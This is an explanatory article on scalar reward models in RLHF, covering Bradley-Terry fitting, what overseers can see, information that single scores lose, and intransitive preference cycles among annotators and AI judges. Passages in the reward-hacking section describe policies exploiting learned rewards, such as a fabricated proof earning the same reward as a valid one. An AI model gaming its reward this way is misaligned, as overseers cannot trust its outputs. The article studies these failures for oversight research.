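# Scalar Reward Models, Direct Preference Estimation and What Overseers Can See

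## How pairwise judgments become a single reward

A large language model first learns to predict text. This gives it knowledge and fluency but leaves open which of many possible answers it should give, so developers shape its behavior in a second phase called post-training. A central post-training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a separate model called the reward model learns to predict which response they would prefer, and developers then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model rates highly. During this training, researchers call the language model the policy, because it is in effect a rule that gives every prompt a probability distribution over responses.

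A standard reward model returns a single number (a scalar) for each response. That number has to represent whatever the annotators noticed about accuracy, tone, length or danger, along with any disagreement between them. Overseers, the people who must judge whether the training feedback and the finished model are sound, often see human preferences only in this compressed form. Whether they lose useful information depends on how the number is produced.

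### Collecting comparisons

*Lecture 5* of Nathan Lambert's course on post-training uses the prompt "Explain opportunity cost in economics" as an example of a task with no definitive answer. Developers sample two responses to the prompt from the policy. Response y might explain the idea through a choice between a concert and an evening of paid work, while response y′ gives a longer textbook definition. An annotator reads both and picks one. The resulting record usually consists of the prompt, the preferred response and the rejected response, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

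Lambert argues in *Lecture 8* for asking people to compare answers rather than write ideal ones, because they can reliably tell which of two answers is better long before they could write the better one. Anthropic used an eight-point scale with no tie option for its early Claude models, while the public leaderboard Chatbot Arena allows ties. Most teams then keep only the direction of the preference for training, so "much better" and "slightly better" become the same label. OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT project, which set the pattern for later RLHF, had labelers rank four to nine responses at a time, producing 6 to 36 pairs per prompt.

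Unlike the answers to a mathematics test, these labels are not ground truth. Annotators follow instructions and work under time pressure, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that they may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong.

### Fitting the scores

In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a model for turning paired comparisons into scores. Applied to responses, it reads:

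P(y ≻ y′ | x) = σ(r(x,y) − r(x,y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The left side is the chance that a randomly drawn annotator prefers y to y′ for prompt x, and r(x,y) is the score of y. Equal scores give 50%. A gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 3 about 95%.

To compute r, developers usually take an existing language model and attach a small layer that reads its internal state at the end of the response and outputs one number. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives the training loss for a single comparison, with y_c as the chosen response and y_r as the rejected one:

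loss = −log σ(r(x,y_c) − r(x,y_r))

The loss is small when the chosen response scores much higher than the rejected one, and it grows as the rejected response overtakes the chosen one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as ordinary logistic regression on reward differences.

Suppose 100 annotators judge the opportunity-cost pair and 80 of them prefer y. The average loss is −0.8 log σ(Δ) − 0.2 log σ(−Δ), where Δ is the score of y minus the score of y′. The loss is lowest when σ(Δ) = 0.8, which gives Δ = ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4, or about 1.39. Increasing Δ to 3 would lower the loss on the 80 votes for y but raise the total loss on the other 20 by more, so the average loss would rise from 0.50 to 0.65.

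Real datasets rarely have 100 votes on one pair. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, point out that a typical response appears in just one comparison. Fitting a single vote on its own would push the gap up without limit. The network's shared parameters prevent this because they have to fit thousands of similar pairs as well, so the 80% is in effect estimated from votes on those other pairs.

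Sun and colleagues also spell out the formula's assumptions about people. Every response has one fixed true score, which each annotator perceives with a personal bias. The difference between an annotator's biases on two responses follows a logistic distribution. Under these assumptions, the 20 people who preferred the textbook definition share the others' standard of a good explanation, and their choices differ because of their biases.

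Only differences between scores for the same prompt are meaningful. Adding 10 to every score doesn't change any predicted preference, and neither does adding a different constant for each prompt, because annotators compare responses to the same prompt. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly documented post-training recipe, used one reward model to score three public datasets of human comparisons. The responses people *rejected* in the Arena Human Preference data averaged 12.08, while the responses people *chose* in the HH-RLHF data averaged −4.23. These averages don't show that the rejected responses were better, and the report warns against using them to rank the datasets, because the scores have no shared zero.

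### Training the policy on the score

The developers now adjust the policy π to raise the expected reward while keeping it close to a reference model π_ref, usually a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) treats this as the standard formulation. In symbols, they maximize

E[r(x,y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where the expectation runs over the policy's own responses. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference model's, and β sets the price of moving. The penalty is there because a reward model is a proxy, and its scores are least trustworthy on responses unlike those it learned from.

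The solution has a known form: π(y|x) is proportional to π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x,y)/β). Follow the two explanations of opportunity cost through it. If the reference model was equally likely to produce either, then with β = 1 the trained policy favors y by four to one, which reproduces the annotators' split. With β = 0.1 the odds are 4 to the tenth power, roughly a million to one. So an 80% majority can turn into near-certainty in the model's behavior, and the developers' choice of β decides how far this goes. (Direct preference optimization, or DPO, exploits the same relation to train on comparisons without a separate reward model, though an implicit scalar reward remains.)

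In practice, developers approach this target by sampling responses, scoring them, and making the high-scoring ones more likely. *Rufus-Air* uses an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which the policy produces a group of responses to one prompt and each response counts as good or bad relative to the others. Any constant the scores share drops out, so it doesn't matter here that the reward has no fixed zero. It can matter elsewhere in training. The final stage of the same recipe penalizes over-long responses only when their raw reward is positive, but the Bradley-Terry loss gives no meaning to a reward of zero. Some recent runs drop the KL penalty, including those in *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026), which take their rewards from expert-built tasks rather than from a learned model of human preference.

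### Why one number became standard

Scalar reward models are used partly because they require less computation. They need one pass per response, so scoring a group of 16 takes 16 passes, while judging every pair would take 120. The 16 scores also rank the responses without a further rule for combining pairwise judgments.

A scalar also pools evidence across comparisons. If 80% of annotators prefer y to y′ and 80% prefer y′ to some third response, the score gaps add up to 2 ln 4, and the model predicts that 94% would prefer y to the third response, even if nobody compared them. That prediction might be wrong, but reward modeling needs such inference because its comparisons are sparse, as figures from Sun and colleagues show. Chatbot Arena had about 1.7 million comparisons for 130 models, more than 26,000 matches per model on average. A reward-modeling dataset often has half as many comparisons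 as responses, too few to estimate each score separately, and it must also yield scores for responses that no annotator has seen. A network that computes scores from the text can handle both problems.

The next step, reinforcement learning, also needs a number to maximize. The field developed around games and control problems in which the designer supplies a numerical reward. Lambert acknowledges that reducing preferences to rewards made the optimization tractable, but blames the same step for many of RLHF's persistent biases.

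The theoretical warrant comes from economics. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that if a person's preferences obey four axioms, a single utility function can represent them, and the person chooses as if maximizing its expected value. The axioms are these:

- Completeness: the person can compare any two options, or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
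- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the ranking, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: mixing the same third outcome, at the same odds, into two options does not change which of them the person prefers.

Lambert holds that essentially none of these conditions is true of RLHF data. The theorem also concerns one decision-maker, whereas a reward model is fitted to the votes of many. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) stresses that a score learned from pooled comparisons reflects an aggregation rule rather than a neutral human preference, and that this rule depends on who was sampled, how the labels were modeled and which loss was used. Lambert still calls the Bradley-Terry form a useful approximation that often works well, but the theorem does not justify the score, so the case for it has to rest on how well it performs.

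### What overseers have to work with

Most overseers work for the developer, but some are outsiders. Those at the developer are the engineers who run post-training, the staff who write labeling instructions, and the red-teamers who try to provoke bad behavior before release. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), the technical report on a reasoning model, lists both internal and independent red-teaming, and side-by-side human comparisons of the model's outputs with competitors'.

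During collection, overseers can read the instructions and the labels, and where several people judged the same item, they can see who disagreed. Much of this information is lost early. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) write in *Position* that current practice trains reward models to predict the majority label and filters out or downweights the items on which annotators disagree most. Outsiders see even less, because labs normally keep their labeling instructions private, and Lambert describes the link from preference data to model behavior as largely unaudited.

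Accuracy on comparisons held back from training, the usual check on a reward model, is weaker evidence than it looks. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) tested reward models that write out a judgment before giving a verdict. It found that accuracy on familiar kinds of data did not by itself predict how well a model worked as a training signal. Partly trained reward models sometimes produced better policies than fully trained ones.

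Overseers follow policy training through curves like those in *Rufus-Air*, which plots training reward, reward on a separate set of prompts, and mean response length. Both reward curves came from the same reward model the policy was being trained on, so the team could use the separate prompts to check whether gains carried over to new questions, but needed other tests to check whether the reward model was right. When the team tried prompts from HelpSteer3, a more varied dataset, the reward climbed slowly, which would have looked like modest progress on its own, but scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse.

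After training, overseers can sample the model's outputs, run benchmarks and red-team it. These checks give them the closest look at the model's actual behavior, but at the stage furthest from the human judgments behind it.

### Where learned reward models remain

Much of post-training no longer needs a model of human preference. If a prompt asks for the sum of all primes below 20, a program can check that the answer is 77. Developers call training on such checks reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) reports that this method has succeeded greatly on mathematics but has not extended to tasks that are hard to verify. Some developers use only verifiable rewards. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that every prompt in its training set has an unambiguous programmatic check, so its team did not have to train a reward model whose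 noise might overwhelm the signal.

The remaining requests are open-ended, and *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) cites an estimate that they make up 56.4% of real use. For these, developers now choose between scalar reward models, generative reward models that reason in text before judging, and rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a language model grades one by one.

*Rufus-Air* uses a classic scalar reward model in the last of its eight stages. The team put it last because policies can easily exploit learned rewards, and a late stage gives them less time to do so. The team also used the model only for conversational prompts, after finding that it could not reliably judge complex instructions. This stage raised the win rate on a creative-writing benchmark, as graded by another language model, from 38.56% to 52.97%.

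Larger developers have been moving away from that design. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) replaces scalar reward models with the policy itself, acting as a generative judge guided by rubrics, which needs little human annotation. NVIDIA made a similar choice in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), arguing that generative models generalize better than Bradley-Terry models and are harder to exploit. Lambert reports that generative models tend to score below existing reward models on reward-model benchmarks. Both claims can be true if, as the scaling study found, test-set accuracy poorly predicts usefulness in training.

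These newer pipelines still use human comparisons. NVIDIA trained its generative judge partly on them. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) applied RLHF after the verifiable tasks to improve the overall quality of interaction. Its successor, described in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), mixes the two kinds of reward in one stage. It then learns chat behavior from a specialist model that the team trained mainly by RLHF, using data that included newly collected preferences.

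Scalar rewards are still in use. NVIDIA's specialist used the mean of its separate rubric scores as its reward, and *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes combining criteria into one scalar as the normal way to use rubrics. The policy in such a system still trains on one number per response, though an overseer may have more to read than that number.

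## What information a single reward keeps, loses and hides

An overseer who reads only the scores may miss information because it is lost or hidden. Information is *lost* when different sets of preferences produce the same scores, so nobody can tell from the model which set produced them. It is *hidden* when it remains in the dataset or inside the reward model's network but doesn't appear in the score. The same fact can be lost to an outsider who has only the reward model but hidden from an engineer who also has the labels. An overseer needs better tools to read hidden information, but needs a different model or new labels to recover lost information.

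### How scores lose information

If pairwise preference probabilities come from differences of scores, a single reward loses nothing, and Bradley-Terry training recovers the probabilities exactly given enough data. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that training otherwise finds the closest set of probabilities a scalar can produce, giving most weight to the pairs that annotators compared most often. Many different sets of preferences have the same closest match.

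The lost information is easiest to see when each response has its own free score. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) explain in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* that, for a fixed schedule of comparisons, the scores then depend only on how many times each response won. Suppose there are three explanations of opportunity cost: A uses the concert, B is the textbook definition and C is a single sentence. A beats B by 20 votes to 10, B beats C by 20 to 10, and C beats A by 20 to 10. Each response has won 30 of its 60 comparisons, so all three get the same score. The scores would be the same if every result were reversed or every pair split 15 to 15.

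A reward model that computes scores from text doesn't follow win totals as exactly, but it still gives each response one number, so the score gaps around any loop must add up to zero. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) work through the same two-to-one cycle in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*. Each pair has log-odds of ln 2, and the three add up to 3 ln 2, or about 2.08, which no choice of scores can produce.

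Dong and colleagues also identify an earlier loss, in the network's internal representation of a response. Two responses with the same representation must get the same score, even if annotators prefer one two to one. A richer representation removes this error but exposes more preference cycles that the scores fail to fit. In their experiments on synthetic data, joke ratings and sushi rankings, the total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. The same tradeoff applies to DPO.

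### What stays hidden in the labels and the network

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, looked for hidden information in the labels of seven preference datasets. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that represents data as a few active features, on the differences between paired responses. A language model described each feature in words, and the team measured how much each feature changed a response's chance of being preferred, controlling for length. In the Chatbot Arena data, refusing a request lowered a response's win rate by 31 percentage points, which often favored toxic content. Relabeling the harmful examples improved safety on a benchmark by 37% without reducing general performance. The audit was incomplete, since the features achieved only about 67% of a trained reward model's improvement over chance in predicting votes.

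A reward model's network also contains information that its score doesn't show. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) describes features inside a reward model, including one for calculation and programming and another for privacy and respectful communication, which are merged into a single score.

Researchers can also make a Bradley-Terry model readable without replacing it. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) ask a language model for reasons to choose each option, condense the reasons into 10 or 15 named dimensions, and find the direction in the model's internal space that matches each one. People can then read what the model inferred from their choice and correct it. In experiments with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing movies, restricting the model to these dimensions improved its predictions, and the corrections could improve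 them further. The named dimensions captured 14–17% of the variation among dilemmas, movies and wines, but only 6% among language-model responses, which are the material that matters here.

### Counting what a scalar has no room for

K responses to one prompt form K(K−1)/2 pairs, each with its own preference probability. A scalar reward model gives each response a score, but only the differences between scores matter, and only K−1 of those are free. For K = 4, there are 6 probabilities but only 3 free differences, and for K = 8 there are 28 but only 7. The surplus is (K−1)(K−2)/2, which Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, give as the dimension of the cyclic part of the preferences, the part that score differences cannot express. *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity* (2025) offers a model between a single score per response and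 a separate probability for every pair. It allows cycles but assumes that a few underlying patterns generate most of the table of probabilities.

With two responses per prompt (K = 2), there is one pairwise comparison and one reward difference, so the dataset has no surplus comparisons, and any information lost concerns comparisons that nobody made. InstructGPT's four to nine responses per prompt leave room for a surplus, but the 28 pairs from one labeler's ranking of eight responses are not independent. Lambert notes that such pairs are so closely related that shuffling them naively into the training data made the reward model overfit. A single ranking also contains no cycles, so any cycle in such data must come from pooling different labelers' rankings.

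A pairwise probability is already an average over people, so it loses further information that the count does not include. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), pairwise comparisons alone cannot identify the mix of preferences among annotators who differ, and identifying it requires rankings of three or more responses. Even a complete table of pairwise probabilities can therefore fail to show who disagrees with whom and about what.

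### When the surplus is only noise

Suppose annotators have no preference among three responses and vote at random, with an odd number of votes on each pair. Each majority is then a fair coin flip, and two of the eight possible outcomes are cycles, so about a quarter of such triples will show a cycle that doesn't reflect any preference. Collecting more votes tends to shrink the margins as a share of the votes, but the chance of a cycle stays at one in four. An overseer therefore has to check how large the margins in a cycle are, not just whether a cycle exists.

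Singh and Davidov do this by adding up the squared differences between the observed preferences and those the best-fitting scores predict, then comparing the total with what noise alone would produce. *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (Makur and Singh, 2024) shows how much data such a test needs when the preferences are yes-or-no votes. With k votes on every pair of n responses, the smallest detectable departure from Bradley-Terry shrinks in proportion to 1/√(nk), so halving it takes four times as many votes per pair.

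Most reward datasets cannot be used to test whether preferences are transitive, because a typical response appears in just one comparison. Singh and Davidov prove that if the compared pairs contain no loop, scores fit them perfectly and no cycle can be detected, whatever people's preferences are. A good Bradley-Terry fit on such data is therefore no evidence of transitivity.

A scalar should discard the surplus if it is noise. Hamilton and colleagues explain that, of all models that match each response's win total, Bradley-Terry has the greatest entropy, which roughly means that it adds the fewest assumptions. The psychologist R. Duncan Luce, whose axiom of choice leads to the same model, doubted that entropy arguments applied to human choices. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) provides direct evidence that some disagreement is noise. Taking the majority vote of three labelers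 raised their agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. The researchers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, but about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed. However, measuring agreement with the researchers counts a labeler with a different but reasonable taste as wrong.

Cycles can also reflect real preferences. Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, point out that even one person can produce them by judging on several criteria. They propose reporting the size of the cyclic remainder next to any ranking, as a "certificate of reliability". In their example of a fairly harmless case, gourmets can't settle on an order for hamburgers, hot dogs and pizza, or for caviar, foie gras and truffles, but nearly all rank the second three above the first three. A reward model trained on preferences like these would rank close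 rivals unreliably but still separate good answers from bad ones.

### Three populations with equal scores

The three explanations of opportunity cost provide a test case. Imagine three populations of annotators:

- (a) Everyone is indifferent among A, B and C, and picks at random when forced to choose.
- (b) Half strongly prefer A to B, and half strongly prefer B to A. Everyone ranks C in the middle.
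- (c) A third rank them A, B, C; a third rank them B, C, A; and a third rank them C, A, B.

Every individual in (c) is consistent, yet two-thirds of them prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. If annotators compare all pairs equally often, a scalar reward model gives A, B and C equal scores in every population. Its average training loss is also the same, 0.693, so the loss curve doesn't help. (In (c), a model free to predict each pair separately could reach 0.637.)

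| Population | A beats B, B beats C, C beats A | Same person asked twice | What the overseer should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Indifferent | 50%, 50%, 50% | Changes their answer half the time | Accept any response, choose on cost or length, and stop buying labels for this prompt |
| (b) Split | 50%, 50%, 50% | Gives the same answer | Find out who is on each side, then adapt to the user, ask them, or consider C as a compromise |
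| (c) Cycle | 67%, 67%, 67% | Gives the same answer | Declare no winner, find out which criteria the groups apply, and choose by an explicit rule |

Equal scores should leave the odds between two responses as they were in the reference model, but learned scores are never exactly equal. With β = 0.1, an accidental gap of 0.2 multiplies those odds by e², or about 7.4. This does no harm in (a), but in (b) it could give half the users the answer they strongly dislike. In (c), whichever response scores highest, two-thirds of annotators would have preferred a particular alternative.

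Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that anonymous forced choices reveal only the average direction of preference on a pair. A 50/50 result could come from people who waver, people who are firmly split, or people who would have called it a tie if allowed. More votes of the same kind won't distinguish these cases, which need different responses. The right response is to average out the noise in the first case, personalize in the second, and ask further questions and perhaps abstain in the third.

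Two kinds of extra label resolve this. The first is a repeat answer from the same annotator, which makes it possible to measure persistent disagreement, meaning the variance between people's average answers when the two choices count as +1 and −1. This variance is twice the difference between the rate at which two different people disagree and the rate at which one person contradicts an earlier answer. It is 0 in (a), and in (b) it is 1, the maximum, for the choice between A and B. The second is an option to abstain, which distinguishes wavering from a tie. In simulations with 512 forced choices per pair and up to 64 labels of each extra kind, Saravanan and colleagues could reliably pick the right response only by using both. They generated these data from their own model, so the result confirms the mathematics but doesn't show how real annotators behave. Their method also treats each pair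 separately, so it would find a two-to-one split on every pair in (c) and miss the cycle.

### The case against scalars in four premises

In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) propose the Proxy Compression Hypothesis, a general version of the case against scalar rewards. A reward compresses many qualities into one signal, so different behaviors can share a score. For example, a valid proof and a fabricated one might earn the same reward. Optimization then pushes the policy toward whichever is easier to produce. This argument applies to every compressed reward, including the pass-or-fail checks used for mathematics. It takes four premises to get from this argument to the conclusion that scalar reward models should be replaced with something an overseer can use.

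1. Human feedback contains cycles, dependence on context and lasting disagreement. Researchers have measured all three, but an opponent can reply that much of what they measured is noise, and the summarization researchers' 95% agreement after discussion gives that reply some force.

2. A scalar reward discards this structure. For cycles this is a matter of arithmetic. For disagreement, the forced and anonymous vote has often discarded it already, and no model trained on those votes can bring it back.

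3. Overseers need the structure to catch failures. Yet some serious failures fit a scalar perfectly. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) gives the example of inattentive annotators who fall back on a preference for familiar formats or concise answers: the resulting scores contain no cycle, but can reverse the judgment the same people would reach with full attention.

4. Another kind of model keeps the structure and shows it in a form people can read. The difficulty is that overseers can already audit the raw labels without changing the reward model, and this is how Movva and colleagues found the votes against refusals.

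The second premise is the most secure, at least for cycles, and the last two matter most in practice. All four must also hold for the *same* structure. A model of pairwise preference can represent the cycle in (c), but it gives A and B even odds in both (a) and (b), so an overseer could not tell from it that half the users strongly dislike the answer they are getting.

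## Intransitive preferences

Preferences are intransitive when annotators favor A over B, B over C, and C over A. These cycles are the clearest case of information that a scalar reward loses. It is less clear whether an overseer should care, because some cycles reflect what people want and others are artifacts of how the votes were collected.

### Where cycles come from

Pooling the votes of people who are each consistent can produce a cycle. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) traces this observation to Ramon Llull's thirteenth-century writings on church elections. The Marquis de Condorcet formalized it in the eighteenth century.

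The three equal groups described earlier rank the explanations of opportunity cost A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, so two-thirds majorities form a cycle, preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. The first group might care most about vividness and favor the concert example (A), the second about precision and favor the textbook definition (B), and the third about brevity and favor the single sentence (C).

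A single person can also produce a cycle by weighing different features in different pairs. Chawla and colleagues cite the psychologist Amos Tversky's 1969 work for this explanation. An annotator who cares equally about vividness, precision and brevity, and picks whichever response wins on two of the three, will prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A every time. The arithmetic is the same as before, with criteria in place of voters. A developer could give each of the three groups its favorite explanation, but that remedy doesn't work for this annotator, who has no favorite.

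The remaining source of intransitivity is noise, including the effect of the order in which responses appear. Suppose an annotator can't tell the three explanations apart and always picks the one on the left. If the pairs appear as A–B, B–C and C–A, the votes form a cycle, and swapping left and right reverses it.

An overseer could look for the cause of a preference cycle by asking the same people for all three comparisons, then asking again with the order swapped. If each person ranks the three options consistently, the cycle comes from pooling their answers. If one person gives the same cycle both times, it comes from how that person weighs features. If the cycle reverses or disappears, it was probably noise. Most reward datasets are too sparse for this check.

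### What a scalar does with a cycle

In the cycle of two-thirds majorities, the log-odds around the loop (the cycle sum) add up to 3 ln 2. Score gaps around a loop must add up to zero, so no scores can fit all three majorities. Scores that fit two of them place A above B by ln 2 and B above C by ln 2. But then A is above C by 2 ln 2, so the model predicts that 80% of annotators prefer A to C, when only a third do. The average loss is 0.81, which is worse than the 0.693 from a three-way tie, the best that any scores can do. A model free to predict each pair separately could reach 0.637, so the cycle adds about 0.057 per comparison to the scalar model's lowest possible loss.

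The tie is exact only because the groups are equal. If 40% of annotators instead want vividness, 35% precision and 25% brevity, the majorities are 65% for A over B, 75% for B over C, and 60% for C over A, which is still a cycle. B has the most wins overall, so it gets the highest score, even though 65% of annotators prefer A to it. B's lead over A is only about 0.07, but with β = 0.1 that roughly doubles the odds of B relative to A in the trained policy. An overseer who reads the three scores will see an ordinary ranking with B slightly ahead of A.

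Preferences can fail to fit scalar scores even without forming a cycle. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, give an example in which an AI judge compares whole models. GPT-4-Turbo won 50% of its comparisons with GPT-4o, which won 68% of its comparisons with Claude 3 Opus. Bradley-Terry scores would therefore predict a 68% win rate for GPT-4-Turbo against Claude 3 Opus, but the actual rate was 72%. The ranking is still consistent, but the sum of the log-odds around the loop differs from zero by 0.19.

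How much a preference cycle adds to a scalar reward model's loss depends heavily on the cycle's margins. A cycle of 51% majorities adds only about 0.0002 per comparison, while a cycle of two-thirds majorities adds nearly 300 times as much, a difference that is lost if cycles are counted without their margins.

### How representations hide or expose cycles

The final layer of a reward model, the score head, works only from the network's internal representation of each response, so that representation determines which cycles the scores have to deal with. Dong and colleagues measure a reward model's excess loss, meaning how far its loss exceeds that of a model that knows every pairwise probability, and split it exactly into two parts:

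excess loss = E[KL(p̄ ‖ p̃)] + E[KL(p̃ ‖ σ(Δr))]

Here p̄ is the share of annotators who prefer one response to the other, p̃ is that share averaged over pairs with the same representation, and σ(Δr) is the share that the scores predict. Each KL term measures how far apart two of these shares are. Dong and colleagues call the first term embedding loss, because it comes from treating different responses as the same. They call the second term agreement cost, because it comes from preferences that no single set of scores can fit.

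Suppose the representation in the equal three-way cycle records only whether a response uses textbook language. The score head then can't distinguish the concert example from the single sentence. A third of annotators prefer the textbook definition to the concert example and two-thirds prefer it to the single sentence, so the textbook definition wins half the time on average against the merged pair. Equal scores fit that average exactly, so the agreement cost is zero and the whole 0.057 is embedding loss. A richer representation that separates all three responses removes the embedding loss, but scores can't fit the cycle it reveals, so the agreement cost rises to 0.057 and the total stays the same.

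In an audit, then, an overseer who looks for cycles among the responses that a reward model can distinguish may find none because the model is too crude to distinguish the relevant ones. In the extreme case, a representation that treats all responses as identical has no cycles.

The general result is a little weaker than the example suggests. Dong and colleagues consider a series of representations, each of which keeps every distinction made by the one before. They prove that, along the series, the squared error from merging responses never rises and a lower bound on the weighted frequency of cycles never falls. The agreement cost could still fall at some steps.

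Cycles also give developers no reason to prefer a cruder representation. A score head on a richer representation can reproduce the old scores without using the added detail, so the lowest total loss it can reach on the same preferences is never higher. If the measured total rises, the cause must be the fitting procedure or overfitting to limited data.

Dong and colleagues used three real datasets: Jester (people's ratings of jokes), Sushi (rankings of types of sushi) and MT-Bench (human judgments of chatbot dialogues). They represented each item with a pretrained text encoder, varied the number of dimensions, and gave one score to each group of items that the representation could not separate. On all three datasets, adding dimensions reduced embedding loss and increased agreement cost. The total was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions, though they say only that this may happen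 for MT-Bench, the only one of the three with language-model responses.

In the Jester and Sushi datasets, the conflict must come from pooling different people's preferences, because one person's numerical joke ratings or sushi ranking can't contain a cycle. The agreement cost also includes milder mismatches, like the one between 68% and 72%, so a rise in it doesn't necessarily mean more cycles.

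The same split applies to DPO. Its implicit reward for a response is β · ln(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), which depends on how much more likely the trained policy is than the reference model to produce that response. This is still one number per response, so the reward differences around any loop sum to zero. In the DPO experiments, Dong and colleagues held the policy and reference model fixed and averaged the implicit rewards within each group. Their curves therefore show how a fixed policy fits the preferences at different levels of detail, but not what DPO training would do with a richer representation.

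They also ask whether training might find a good compromise by itself, since developers usually train the representation and score head together. In their model of training, the reward model learns from comparisons, the distribution of responses shifts toward those with high scores, and the process repeats. They prove that neither the error from merging responses nor the frequency of preference cycles has to fall from round to round. The process can settle only when every response still in the data has the same score, because any remaining difference would shift the distribution again. The total excess loss grew over ten simulated rounds. Their model of training omits ordinary RLHF's penalty for moving away from a fixed reference model, so the simulation is better evidence that the problem is possible than that it is typical.

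### How often judges produce cycles

All rates in the table below come from AI judges, language models that compare responses in place of people. Xu and colleagues had two OpenAI models compare three systems' answers to each instruction in AlpacaEval, a benchmark of open-ended requests. They averaged the verdicts over both presentation orders and counted the instructions that produced a cycle. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) assembled 1.3 million human comparisons of long answers to questions and tested three AI judges for cycles. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama 3 judges on two preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2, varying the order of the responses. The table gives the UltraFeedback results.

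| Study | AI judge | Cycle rate |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | 3.98–8.45% |
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 20.87–22.86% |
| Jahan and colleagues | GPT-4o | 4.7% |
| Jahan and colleagues | Llama-4 | 12.2% |
| Jahan and colleagues | Gemini-2.5 | 15.3% |
| Tripathi and colleagues | Llama 3 70B | 7.6% |
| Tripathi and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | 10.8% |

A judge that picked each winner at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of triples, so GPT-3.5-Turbo did only slightly better than chance. Position bias affected at least one of its three comparisons on more than 96% of instructions. One would expect such cycles from a judge that can barely tell the answers apart.

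The rates are not strictly comparable across studies. Jahan and colleagues exclude a triple as untestable if the first two comparisons already rule out a cycle, for example because B beats both A and C. A judge choosing at random would produce a cycle in half of the remaining triples, so even Gemini-2.5's 15.3% is far below chance.

GPT-4-Turbo's rate of cycles was 3.98% when the three systems differed clearly in quality and 8.45% when they were similar. Some cycles remained even on instructions where swapping the order changed none of the three verdicts, so position bias cannot explain them all. Xu and colleagues suggest that the judge applies different criteria to different pairs when the answers are close in quality. In their prompting experiments, asking the judge to reason step by step reduced its position bias but increased its cycles. Reasoning may have brought more criteria into play,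 though the experiments did not test this.

These cycles mostly averaged out over many instructions. Xu and colleagues found none when they compared 20 systems by overall win rate, averaged over both presentation orders. This is reassuring for leaderboards, but less so for reward models, which have to score responses to a single prompt.

*ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a much higher figure, 67.96% for the judge Qwen2.5-Max, but this is a different measure, the share of responses that belong to any cyclic group. The test compared seven systems' responses to each question, which makes 35 possible triples, and a single cycle adds at least three of the seven responses to the count. The paper also recorded a tie whenever the verdict changed with the order of the responses, and treated each tie as a link in both directions. Such links can complete a loop, so position bias adds to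 the total.

None of these figures measures how often human preferences form cycles. Jahan and colleagues collected human votes, but their cycle rates are for the AI judges. AI judges are a poor substitute for people here. When a reward model is trained on many annotators, the most important source of cycles is the combining of different people's tastes, and repeated verdicts from one model don't combine them.

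Voting theory gives a rough benchmark for how often majority preferences form cycles. If every annotator is consistent but holds one of the six possible rankings of three responses at random, a large group will produce a majority cycle about 8.8% of the time. Cycles should usually be rarer when annotators share tastes. *Statistical impossibility and possibility of aligning LLMs with human preferences* (2025), which Dong and colleagues cite, proves that under a probabilistic model of preferences at least one cycle becomes almost certain. But one cycle among many responses is compatible with a low rate of cycles per triple.

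### The case for ignoring cycles

If cycles are rare, or mostly errors, developers might do better to clean their data than to replace the scalar reward. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) provide the best practical evidence for this view in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. They trained eight reward models using only the Bradley-Terry loss, on 26 million comparisons selected from a pool of 40 million. One of their 8-billion-parameter models averaged 79.3 across seven reward-model benchmarks, while the best earlier open model in their comparison, with 70 billion parameters, averaged 73.8. Their smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, nearly matched the team's previous 27-billion-parameter model.

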